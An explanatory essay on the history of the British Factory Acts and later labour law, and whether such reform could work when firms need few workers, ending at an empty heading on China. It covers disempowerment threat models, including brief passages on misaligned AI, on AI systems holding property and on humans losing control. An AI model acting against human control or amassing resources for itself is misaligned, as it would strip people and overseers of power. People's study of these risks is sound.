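# Could nineteenth-century labour reform be adapted to an economy that needs few workers?

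## Nineteenth-century labour reform and the question it raises today

Labour reform means the laws and institutions that set minimum terms for work, such as age limits, maximum hours, inspection, accident compensation and the right to organise. Britain passed its first such law for factories in 1802, to protect pauper children in textile mills, and most industrial countries followed over about the next hundred years. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) traces how the British laws, known as the Factory Acts, grew to cover nearly every manual trade in manufacturing. All of these laws regulated employers who needed workers. The question today is whether such reform could work on businesses that run largely on machines and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

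### Why cotton mills employed children

Children worked long before there were factories. On farms they minded cattle and pulled weeds. In cottage industries, according to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, they worked alongside their parents, usually for twelve hours a day with breaks for meals. In the cotton mills, they worked on a stranger's premises and had to keep pace with a machine.

Early mills ran on water power, so owners built them beside streams in remote valleys, where power was cheap but workers were scarce. They filled the mills with parish apprentices, destitute children whom local Poor Law officials bound to a master for a term of years. The master fed, clothed and housed them but paid no wages. Tuttle cites a conservative estimate that apprentices made up a third of the workforce in country mills around 1784, and 80 to 90 per cent in some mills. When steam engines came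 into general use in the early nineteenth century, owners could move to the towns and hire "free" children, who lived with their parents, so employers did not have to feed them. By 1833, on Tuttle's figures, children under thirteen were roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the workforce in cotton, wool, flax and silk mills, and those between thirteen and eighteen were another 23 to 57 per cent.

Children's low wages explain much of this. Spinning machines had broken skilled work into simple steps, many of which a child could do. A "piecer", for instance, joined threads that snapped. Managers also thought children obedient and unlikely to form unions. Often the adult spinner, rather than the mill owner, chose and paid the child. George Gould told a House of Commons committee in 1816 that spinners who could get a child for a shilling, or a shilling and sixpence, would not pay an older one three to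 seven shillings. Poverty and custom also led families to send their children to work.

Hutchins and Harrison draw on an anonymous pamphlet about Manchester in 1825, where the customary working day was fourteen hours, commonly from six in the morning to eight at night. Most mills allowed half an hour for breakfast and up to an hour for dinner. Adult spinners got these breaks, but on three or four days a week the children stayed to clean the machinery, eating by mouthfuls while dust and cotton fluff fell around them. An extract in The Peel Web's *Report of the Commissioners on the employment of children in factories* puts Manchester's regular working hours at twelve by 1833, a figure that probably excludes meals.

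Child workers were also mistreated outside factories. In 1801 a court sentenced a master named Jouvaux to twelve months' hard labour for his treatment of sixteen apprentices, who shared two beds and did embroidery, a trade that new machinery had hardly changed. Hutchins and Harrison conclude that the use of children in factories continued habits that were already old.

### The Factory Acts, 1802 to 1878

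Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and member of Parliament, introduced the *Factory Act 1802* after admitting to gross mismanagement in his own factories. The Act applied to mills with three or more apprentices or twenty or more other workers, but most of its clauses concerned only apprentices. Apprentices could work no more than twelve hours a day, excluding meals, and their night work had to end by the middle of 1804. Each was to have two suits of clothes and, for the first four years of the apprenticeship, lessons in reading, writing and arithmetic during working hours. No more than two could share a bed. Every mill covered by the Act also had to limewash its walls twice a year and let in fresh air. Local magistrates chose two "visitors" in each county, normally a magistrate and a clergyman, to enforce the Act. According to UK Parliament's history of the Acts, these visitors were often acquaintances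 of the mill owners. The ordinary fine was two to five pounds.

The Act of 1819 was the first to cover children who were not apprentices. Robert Owen, who ran the New Lanark mills in Scotland, had drafted a stronger measure that applied to all textile mills, set a minimum age of ten, limited everyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours' work a day, and provided for paid inspectors. Parliament restricted it to cotton mills, lowered the minimum age to nine, set a limit of twelve hours a day, excluding meals, for those under sixteen, and left enforcement with the magistrates. An Act of 1825 shortened Saturday to nine hours. Another in 1831 extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under eighteen and banned night work for those under twenty-one.

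UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* extended the law from cotton to the other powered textile mills, except lace. Mills other than silk mills could no longer employ children under nine. Young people under eighteen could work at most twelve hours a day and 69 hours a week, and not at all between half past eight at night and half past five in the morning. UK Parliament's website gives the limit for younger children as eight hours a day, while The National Archives gives nine. The statute's operative text sets limits of nine hours in any one day and 48 in any one week. Eight is the figure in the clause's heading, and also the daily average when 48 hours are spread evenly over six days. The limits for younger children applied at first to those under eleven and, after thirty months, to all those under thirteen. The same children had to attend school for two hours a day, six days a week.

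The larger change in 1833 was in enforcement. The Crown appointed four inspectors, who could enter a mill at any hour when it was running, question people on oath, make binding rules and try offenders themselves. Employers faced fines of one to twenty pounds, and parents who let a child work illegally faced a fine of twenty shillings. England had no compulsory registration of births until 1837, so a surgeon had to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old before the child could work.

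The 1844 Factory Act extended the law to women, who could now work no more than twelve hours on weekdays and nine on Saturday, the same limits as for young people under eighteen. It also created the half-time system for children. According to the factory inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor, whose account appears in Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act*, children could work six and a half hours, in either the morning or the afternoon, or ten hours on alternate days. In exchange, Parliament lowered the minimum age to eight. Owners now had to fence dangerous machinery, which is why UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* treats the Act as in effect Britain's first health and safety act. According to UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844*, inspectors lost their powers to act as magistrates and make rules, but they could appoint the surgeons who certified age, and their deputies gained the right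 to enter every part of a factory.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 shortened the working day in textile mills for women and young people aged thirteen to eighteen. Cooke-Taylor, in Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*, gives the weekly limits as 63 hours from July 1847 and 58 from May 1848. The historian John F. C. Harrison, in *Ten Hours Act*, breaks the 58 hours down into ten hours each weekday and eight on Saturday.

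The new limit still let a mill schedule the ten hours at any time between half past five in the morning and half past eight at night. Some owners sent people out and called them back in "relays", which kept the engines running for up to fifteen hours and made it impossible for inspectors to tell how long each person had worked. After a court held in 1850 that relays were legal, Parliament fixed the period of work itself, from six to six or seven to seven, with an hour and a half for meals and a two o'clock finish on Saturday. In exchange, the working week rose by two hours to sixty. In 1853 Parliament required children's work to fall within the same period.

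From 1845 Parliament also extended the factory laws to other industries one at a time, including print works, bleaching, lace and pottery. In 1867 it added manufacturing establishments with fifty or more people, and UK Parliament's *Workshop Regulation Act 1867* covered smaller ones. UK Parliament's *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* then combined these laws into one code for factories and workshops. It set the minimum age at ten and kept older children on half-time work with compulsory school attendance. In textile factories, women and young people worked within a twelve-hour period that included two hours for meals, could not work more than four and a half hours without a break, and finished in the early afternoon on Saturdays. State inspectors enforced the code, and a person injured by unfenced machinery could receive compensation out of the employer's penalty.

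### Unions, accidents, schools and the American laws

At first, workers could not bargain for such terms themselves, because the Combination Act of 1799 prohibited collective bargaining (Tony Blair Institute, *The Industrial Revolution, Politics and Public Policy*, 2019). Parliament repealed the ban in 1824 but narrowed the new freedom a year later. The Trade Union Act of 1871 gave unions secure legal status, and an Act of 1875 exempted peaceful strikes from the law of criminal conspiracy.

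In 1884, Germany set up compulsory accident insurance, paid for by employers. Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 made employers in listed dangerous trades compensate injured workers regardless of fault. The early Factory Acts had required schooling only for children working in mills, but Acts of 1876 and 1880 made it a general duty in England and Wales.

In the United States, the states regulated child labour first. Massachusetts in 1836 barred manufacturers from employing children under fifteen who had not spent three months of the previous year at school, and in 1842 it limited children under twelve to ten hours a day. Other states followed, with very different standards. Congress tried to set a national standard in 1916 by banning interstate trade in goods from factories that used child labour, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918. Congress then taxed the profits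 of firms that employed children, and the Court struck that down too, in 1922. Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few ratified it. The federal law that lasted was the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a minimum age of sixteen for most work covered by the Act and eighteen for dangerous jobs, along with a minimum wage and overtime pay.

### A duty owed to a person at work

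Nearly all of these measures place a legal duty on employers for the benefit of the people who work for them. The schooling laws also bound parents. Union law instead lifted a prohibition and left workers to bargain with employers for such duties, but it too depends on people having jobs.

The form has a weakness that showed early, when mills in the towns turned from apprentices to "free" children and the magistrates who enforced the hours clause of 1802 found that they had no authority over the new workers. Owners had stayed within the law by no longer employing the kind of person it protected. Even the fencing rule of 1844 concerned machinery that children or young persons were liable to pass or work near.

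Some reformers wanted to regulate the machines directly. In the early 1850s the Short Time Committees, the workers' groups that had campaigned for the ten-hour day, asked Parliament to restrict the "moving power" by stopping the engines at a set hour. In 1853 J. M. Cobbett, a member of Parliament, introduced a Bill to stop them from half past five in the afternoon until six the next morning, and he said openly that his aim was to shorten the hours of adult men. He had to withdraw it. The Bill would have prevented even a mill with no workers from running at night, which the hours clauses of the 1878 Act did not do.

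Modern employment law keeps the old form but separates employees from independent contractors. An employee works under another's direction and is protected by employment law. An independent contractor is a person or company that sells a service on its own account and lacks most employment rights. A firm that hires a plumber to mend a pipe owes the plumber the agreed price, but not a pension or paid holidays. Courts use several tests to tell the two apart, all of which developed around human workers and their customers.

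### Three degrees of needing people

Capital means the machines, buildings, software and computing power used in production, and by extension their owners. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. Leaving the self-employed aside, it equals the average wage divided by output per worker, so it falls whenever output per worker grows faster than wages. The Tony Blair Institute, citing the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, reports that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent and real weekly wages by 12 per cent. If both figures used the same prices and hours, the labour share would have fallen by almost a quarter.

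Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue in *The Past and Future of Work* that this period may be the only real precedent for what automation could do now, because of its scale and because its machines replaced human muscle and dexterity much as AI developers hope to replace cognition. They add that over two centuries the economy as a whole has created more jobs than it has lost, though many workers became unemployed or saw their skills lose value. AI has revived the fear that machines will take the new jobs as well. "An economy that needs few workers" can therefore mean different things.

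An economy that needs few workers can mean one in which businesses need fewer workers than before. For example, a warehouse that once employed five hundred people might now employ two hundred. Those two hundred are still employees with enforceable rights, and the other three hundred can look for work elsewhere.

Businesses may instead need almost no workers. A company might consist of its owners, some software and a few service contracts, so an employer's duties would benefit almost nobody. People in general would not necessarily become poor, because hospitals, building sites and schools in the same economy could be short of staff.

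In the extreme case, human work would add little to output anywhere in the economy. Workers' bargaining power would then depend on their replacement cost, which is what an employer would pay to have the same work done without them. If an AI agent or a robot can do an hour of almost anyone's work for a dollar, few employers will pay a person much more than that, and a strike will cost them little.

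The main positions on adapting labour reform rest on different assumptions about which of these will happen. The view that reform depended on owners needing workers applies fully only where human work adds little. While firms are only shrinking their staffs, the remaining workers may still have leverage because they can withhold their labour. Extending labour law to protect people from replacement works only while they still have jobs, so it suits businesses that need fewer workers but protects fewer people as staff leave. Turning employers' duties into taxes and shared ownership becomes more attractive as payrolls shrink, and it does not depend on anyone having a job. Contractor law matters most for the nearly empty company, which may buy from a software supplier what it used to buy from a freelance worker. Those who expect businesses to keep needing people accept that particular firms may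 end up with almost no workers, but deny that human work will lose its value across the economy.

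## The view that reform depended on owners needing workers

This view holds that workers won better terms from employers and governments because neither could do without them. A mill owner in 1833 might resent the factory inspector, but still needed spinners and piecers to spin cotton. If this is right, an economy that needs few workers has lost what made labour reform possible, and new laws modelled on the old ones would be hard to pass and could easily be repealed.

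### Structural and associational power

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Wright (2000) distinguishes two sources of workers' power. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy, because production stops or costs more without them. In his two examples, employers struggle to replace workers they lose when labour is scarce, and a small group of workers in a key industry can halt far more than its own work. Associational power comes from organising in unions, parties or works councils (bodies that represent staff inside a firm).

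Beverly Silver, in *Forces of Labor* (2003), generalized these two examples into two kinds of bargaining power, marketplace and workplace. A nurse in a town short of nurses has marketplace power. A crane crew in a busy port has workplace power even when unemployment is high, because ships queue when the crane stops.

A machine that can do a job reduces workers' marketplace power by easing the employer's shortage of people, but it may raise their workplace power for a while. In a warehouse that ships as much as before with fewer staff, each remaining worker handles more goods, so a walkout by a few holds up more of the shipments. That advantage lasts until a machine can do the remaining workers' tasks too.

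Workers keep some associational power when jobs disappear, because their unions can still lobby and campaign. But a union that cannot stop production has less to offer its members, and Wright notes that structural power may influence associational power.

### What a strike can win

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day, after the cost of materials. The employer pays a wage *w* and keeps 100 − *w*. If a machine could make the same goods for *c* a day, including its purchase, power and upkeep, the employer will keep the worker only while *w* is no higher than *c*. The employer also will not pay more than 100, because the job would then lose money. The highest wage the worker can bargain for is therefore the smaller of 100 and *c*. The lowest is what the worker could get elsewhere, say 30.

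If the machine costs 90, an employer paying a wage of 30 makes 70 a day from the worker, against 10 from the machine, so a strike could win a rise of up to 60. The size of the rise depends on how long each side can hold out. An even split would raise the wage to 60.

When the machine's cost falls to 40, the worker can gain at most 10 by striking, and an even split gives a wage of 35. Only the machine's cost has changed. The worker still produces 100 a day and may belong to the same union.

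If the machine costs 5, no wage suits both the employer and the worker. The employer will install the machine whether or not anyone strikes, and the worker has to look elsewhere for the job that pays 30. If similar machines can also do that job, its wage will fall below 30.

This result is weaker if the machine takes time to install. Suppose the machine that costs 5 takes sixty days. Until then the employer has no substitute, and at a wage of 30, each day of a strike costs 70 in lost profit per worker. Each worker could hold out for up to 70 extra a day over those sixty days, or 4,200 in total. A union might take that as severance pay or retraining, but could not turn it into a lasting wage.

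Replacement cost also includes the cost of hiring other people. If strikebreakers will do the job for 35, the limit is 35 even when the machine costs 90. Unions have traditionally dealt with this by organising everyone in a trade, but they cannot organise machines. A legislature can make machines more expensive, however. A tax of 50 a day on the machine that costs 40 would raise its cost to 90 and restore the bargaining range of the first case. Replacement cost therefore limits what workers can win from an employer, but not what voters can win from a government.

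### When workers' power also benefits owners

Under the bargaining limit, every gain for workers is a loss for the employer, yet some owners have prospered for decades alongside strong unions. Wright explains this with a reverse-J curve, which plots owners' interests against workers' associational power. Owners do best when workers are unorganised. As unions gain the strength to raise wages and restrict firing, owners do worse. Past some threshold of union strength, owners do better again, though never as well as when workers are unorganised.

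The recovery comes from problems that owners cannot solve alone. Each firm would like to pay its own workers little while other firms pay theirs enough to buy its goods. Widespread unions stop any one firm from paying less than the rest. At full employment, firms bid up wages by poaching workers from each other, and a strong central union can restrain both the firms and its own members. Workers who do not fear for their jobs also share information more freely and help their firm bring in new technology. Wright's main examples are Germany's works councils and Sweden's central bargaining until the mid-1980s.

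Wright presents the curve as theory and admits that direct evidence for its shape is hard to find. He cites Calmfors and Driffill, who compared eighteen mostly rich countries between 1963 and 1985 and found the best economic performance where wage bargaining was either highly centralised or highly decentralised. He also cites Hicks and Kenworthy, who found faster growth where union membership was low or high than where it was middling. Both studies measured whole economies rather than what owners gained.

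If the curve is roughly right, automation weakens both parts of it, because owners lose less from strikes and gain less from cooperation. A firm with no staff has no use for a works council, and wage restraint matters little where wages are a small part of costs. Firms would still want customers with money, but those that export or sell to other businesses depend less on spending by workers at home. Wright expected globalisation to have a similar effect, because threats to move production abroad had already reduced the pressure on wages. He also thought that tougher competition could make cooperation more valuable where people must solve problems together to use advanced technology. That would help workers in firms that still have a sizeable staff.

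### The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument from employers to governments. They hold that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology firms offered free meals and laundry because they badly needed programmers. Once AI can do the work more cheaply, neither governments nor companies have the same financial reason to spend on people.

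The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their people. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, uses "capital" to mean factories and data centres as well as money. Its main concern is that people in general would lose influence, more than that wealth would be unequal.

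Drago and Laine expect governments to rely less on taxing people's incomes and more on taxing AI companies. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see a large rise in that share as a sign that the curse was taking hold. They also answer two common objections. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but a state that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Businesses would not need wage earners as customers, because the owners of land, energy, computing power and robots could trade with one another.

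The claim about employers follows from the bargaining limit once machines are cheap enough. Drago and Laine use history to support the claim about states. They draw on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies reorganise around their main technology. On this account, industrial states gained from having educated workers, efficient markets and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. They also use an example from MacInnes and colleagues, in which bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Power spread when iron made it possible to arm much of the population. Drago and Laine accept that an incentive does not determine the outcome, because cultures and institutions are slow to change.

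Three of their steps rest largely on assumption:

- AI and robots will do nearly all work for less than people can live on. Drago and Laine expect manual work to last longer, until robotics catches up.
- Financial return explains most of what states spend on people. Pensions are an awkward case, since retired people do little taxable work but do vote.
- People's political power will fade along with their economic value. For autocracies there is an argument: AI would help rulers to spot threats early, and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. For democracies there is much less of one, and Drago and Laine themselves think that strong democratic institutions could break the curse.

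They add that a country could fall behind its rivals if it taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. They don't establish how easily the companies can move or whether governments agree on a common tax, and the risk depends on both.

### Gradual Disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) reach the bleaker conclusion that owners and officials may lose control as well. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on human work and thought. *Position*, the version of the paper for a 2025 machine-learning conference, describes machines becoming more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. People could lose influence without any AI plotting against them, because organisations that keep people in charge would lose ground to those that do not. Losing influence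 in one area would also speed the loss in the others.

The pressure to replace people in paid work is the best-supported part of the argument, because it requires only cheaper machines and competing firms. Kulveit and colleagues also have to assume that competition will defeat efforts by the people at the top to stay in charge, and that today's institutions serve people reasonably well because they depend on them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the second assumption. If institutions already respond poorly to people, the ability to notice and correct further decline may be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

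### Needing workers has also meant coercing them

The history of work raises a more serious doubt about that assumption. Plantation owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved, and feudal lords needed serfs to work their land. When the Black Death made labour scarce in England, Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages at their earlier level. Early cotton mills relied on unpaid parish apprentices, who could not leave. Drago and Laine themselves describe almost all farming societies as hierarchical, although those societies depended on the labour of most of their people.

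Industrial Britain also coerced adults who were legally free. Under the law of master and servant, a worker who left a job before the contract ended could go to prison, and Parliament did not abolish these criminal penalties until 1875. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that prosecutions of workers rose when higher prices for textiles, iron and coal made employers want more labour. After 1875, wages rose more, and responded more strongly to demand for labour, in the counties that had prosecuted more. While the penalties lasted, employers had used the courts to hold on to workers when demand for labour should have let those workers ask for more.

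The example of the worker who produces 100 a day shows why. Replacement cost sets the highest wage an employer will pay, but the lowest wage a worker will accept depends on what happens if they leave. If leaving means prison, a worker may accept 10, even though the employer could afford 90. When employers need workers more, only the upper limit rises. Workers benefit from this when they are free to leave, which raises the lower limit, and free to organise, which helps them claim more of the difference between the two.

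This weakens the view as history. Owners' need for workers cannot by itself explain why workers had better terms in 1880 than in 1800, since mills needed labour in both years. Part of the explanation has to be legal and political. For example, the 1875 repeal came eight years after Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns.

This objection weakens the view less as a forecast. If a machine can replace a worker for 5 a day, the worker cannot bargain for more than 5, even if free to quit and join any union. The worker's only gain is that nobody has a reason to imprison them for quitting.

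### Could people live on shares instead?

Several replies to Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could disappear but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Fewer people would then hold economic power, but it would still belong to people. An online commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that today's shareholders receive most of the surplus from companies they barely understand. One of the paper's authors replied that the denial of rights to AIs would probably be the first safeguard to fail. An AI with property rights could keep what it earned.

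This reply's concessions matter more for labour reform than its objections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that only a small fraction of people will own capital that brings in significant income. It also agrees that states lose an incentive to serve citizens whose work has no economic value. The two sides disagree about whether shareholders and officials would keep control, but both views offer little reassurance to people who live on wages.

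Wage earners could try to become owners while they still have wages. In the model of a competitive economy in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), wages can rise while the labour share falls. The paper estimates that the labour share in twelve industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages. Workers could use the extra pay to buy shares. However, the paper warns that if they end up owning little of the capital, the political dangers could extend to the stability of democratic government. The model also describes an economy that still combines people with machines, so its result is less useful if human work comes to add almost nothing.

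Buying into the right companies can be difficult too. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, observed that an American retirement account could not hold a direct stake in the AI company xAI, while the sultan of Oman could. Ownership also may not protect its holders for ever. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, notes that the landed aristocracy held almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution and still lost its dominance. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they can lose income. But people who live on dividends depend more on the state to enforce property rights, because if they lose their savings, they cannot go back to work in an economy with no use for their labour.

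### Misaligned AI and the vote

Critics also argue that the worst outcome requires misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would see their own loss of control coming if they had truthful AI advisers, and that they are few enough to agree on how to stop it. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The essay is presented as rough notes from a couple of days' work, so this figure is only an opinion. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* sees a gap in this reasoning because people have conflicting wishes, and an AI that faithfully respects someone's wish to avoid causing trouble may help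 them towards a result they will regret.

Workers' bargaining power does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. An employer whose machines always follow instructions has more reason to do without staff, because machines that need no supervision cost less to use.

In the reply most relevant to labour reform, *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies built around AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. They could ban AI from critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only as they build a record of trustworthiness. They could also tax these companies and share out the proceeds. These measures rely on people's political power and do not require employers to need workers. Drago and Laine list that power alongside people's economic value, and largely assume that it will decline in democracies.

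A defender of this view can answer that governments extended and respected the vote partly because they needed the voters as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If so, habit and law might preserve the vote for some time after that need ends, but governments might find it easier to ignore. People would then have a strong reason to push for legislation early, while employers still need enough of them for a strike to hurt.

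## The view that labour law can be extended to protect people from replacement

The cost of replacing workers limits what a strike can win, but a legislature can raise that cost or forbid some replacements. Unions, many labour scholars and some legislators therefore treat the rules of work as political choices. They argue that legislatures can set rules for AI today, just as Parliament limited working hours and required employers to fence machines.

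Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which AI assistance raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. A company can use such a gain to raise pay, shorten hours, serve more customers, or cut staff and keep the savings. According to Marciniak, the outcome depends partly on workers' bargaining power. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult staff, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it. IPPR also wants workers on company boards. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace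 does not justify waiting to act.

The customer-support example fits this view because the company still needed its agents. Several places already have rules for that situation, and California's are among the most detailed.

### California's laws of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work that the state's union federation had sponsored. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, admits that the country has few others.

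From 1 July 2027, Senate Bill 947 bars employers of any size from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, for instance from a manager's evaluations or the employee's work, and may not use a result that the person cannot corroborate. The employee must receive a written notice with a human contact, and can ask for a description of the personal data used in the decision.

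The human review could be superficial. Reviewers may use the same data that produced the system's output, and the Act does not limit how many decisions one reviewer can approve in a day. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system to make a decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not mainly rely on the system.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions covered "workers" rather than employees, and included "deactivation", the word delivery and ride-hailing apps use for cutting off a driver. They also let workers sue for damages. The final Act leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

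SB 947 regulates how an employer decides to dismiss someone, but not the reason. If a manager concludes, without advice from software, that an AI agent could do the work of forty clerks, SB 947 allows the manager to dismiss all forty.

Senate Bill 951 comes closer to that case. California already required 60 days' notice before a layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days, at any site that had employed at least 75 people in the past year. An analysis for the California State Assembly pointed out that employers did not have to say when AI was the cause. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the Act requires them to say so if AI or other automation is a substantial cause. The notice must list the occupations and number of people affected, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. The state will publish summaries of the notices. The Act sets no start date,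 so it takes effect on California's usual date, 1 January 2027.

This bill was also narrowed. An early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required employers to give 90 days' notice once automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Displaced staff at employers with more than 100 workers would have had the right of first bid on other jobs in the firm. Employers would also have had to report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final Act only requires a state department to study the effect of AI on hiring and report by 2028.

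The other two laws concern surveillance. Assembly Bill 1883 bans AI tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) describes exemptions for industries under federal law or contracts. Assembly Bill 1331 generally bans electronic surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

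Newsom also signed several other laws that month requiring a person to do particular work. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that stops California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, and another that keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals. A third requires businesses to provide a human customer-service representative within fifteen minutes of a request. AB 2148 requires public schools' employees and contractors to be people. Merchant reports that another Act gives local newsrooms a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each additional one. A newsroom that replaces a reporter with software loses the credit, so the Act makes replacing a reporter more expensive.

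Newsom has been less willing to give workers a say before employers introduce AI. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the forerunner of SB 947. HR Dive reported that SB 7 would have made employers tell workers in advance about automated decision systems. Newsom objected that the notice rules were too broad and would cover harmless tools. Merchant reports that he vetoed two more bills in 2026, one to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals and another to make public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members' work.

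### What disclosure has revealed so far

New York began asking employers about AI in their layoff notices in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer's notice cited AI in the year after the change. Yet across the United States, employers had blamed AI for more than 142,000 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November. The two counts cover different places and sizes of layoff, so they need not match, but zero is suspiciously low for New York. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether employers have to answer.

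Employers also have reasons not to disclose that AI replaced workers. A company can honestly call a layoff a reorganisation when AI is one of several causes, and admitting to replacement risks bad publicity. California's detailed questions will make a false answer riskier, but the employer still first decides whether AI was a substantial cause. Connecticut has had a similar rule since October 2026. At the federal level, Giella reports, a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make both businesses and government agencies tell the Labor Department when they lay people off because of AI.

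These laws give people time to look for work and give legislators better figures, but they do not stop an employer from laying people off.

### Union agreements on AI

Unions have won firmer limits where they could stop production. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Its agreement with the Hollywood studios barred the studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and required them to tell writers when material given to them came from AI. The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, such as three for a season of up to six episodes, unless one writer wrote every episode.

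Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, then secured a six-year contract that kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Las Vegas hotel workers' 2023 contracts instead promised $2,000 for each year of service to anyone who lost a job to new technology.

In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American west coast agreed to let employers bring in labour-saving machinery. In return, employers paid $29 million over about five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off registered dockers. The agreement protected existing members well but did not keep the jobs open for the next generation, because employers could let the workforce shrink as people retired.

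All of these unions bargained while employers still needed their members. A contract lasts only for its term, and the union may have less bargaining power when the contract expires. If ships can be unloaded without dockers by then, employers will have little reason to renew a ban on automated terminals.

### Shorter hours at full pay

The Ten Hours Act shortened the working day. Some politicians and unions now want to use a shorter week to share out the work that AI leaves. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act in 2024, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would lower the American threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years and forbid employers to cut pay to match the shorter hours.

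Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 40,000 hours, and AI takes over a fifth of the work. The firm could cover the remaining 32,000 hours with 800 people working 40 hours each or all 1,000 working 32. If it keeps everyone at full pay, its wage bill stays the same and the employees receive the whole gain as free time. If it dismisses 200, it saves a fifth of the wage bill.

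Paying a 40-hour wage for 32 hours of work raises the cost of each hour by a quarter. An employee paid $800 a week goes from $20 an hour to $25, so a machine that can do the work for $22 an hour becomes worth buying. The problem grows as more work is automated. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, each of the 1,000 employees would have four hours a week, and each hour would cost ten times as much as before.

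Small trials of shorter working hours have gone well. In Britain in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers tried shorter hours without a pay cut for six months, and 56 of them continued afterwards. However, these employers had volunteered, presumably because they expected to manage it. The result was worse in France, which made a compulsory cut in its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, with little loss of pay. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had worked 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than those already on shorter hours. The French reform came without the sudden rise in output per hour that AI is supposed to provide, so it may be too gloomy a guide.

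### Benefits that move with the worker

People who leave a job often lose the training, representation or insurance that came with it. IPPR proposes "portable benefits" to prevent this. A levy would finance a fund that all workers join automatically. Each worker could spend the balance in a digital wallet on union membership, training or legal help from accredited organisations.

This would help the three hundred people who leave a shrinking warehouse, since their benefits would not depend on finding another employer of the same kind. It would also give unions a source of income outside large workplaces. But the benefits would depend on continued contributions, which would fall as firms employed fewer people. At 1 per cent of wages, with average pay of £30,000, a firm with 1,000 employees would contribute £300,000 a year and a firm with ten would contribute £3,000. A firm with no employees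 would contribute nothing unless the government charged the levy on something other than wages.

### China's limits on dismissal

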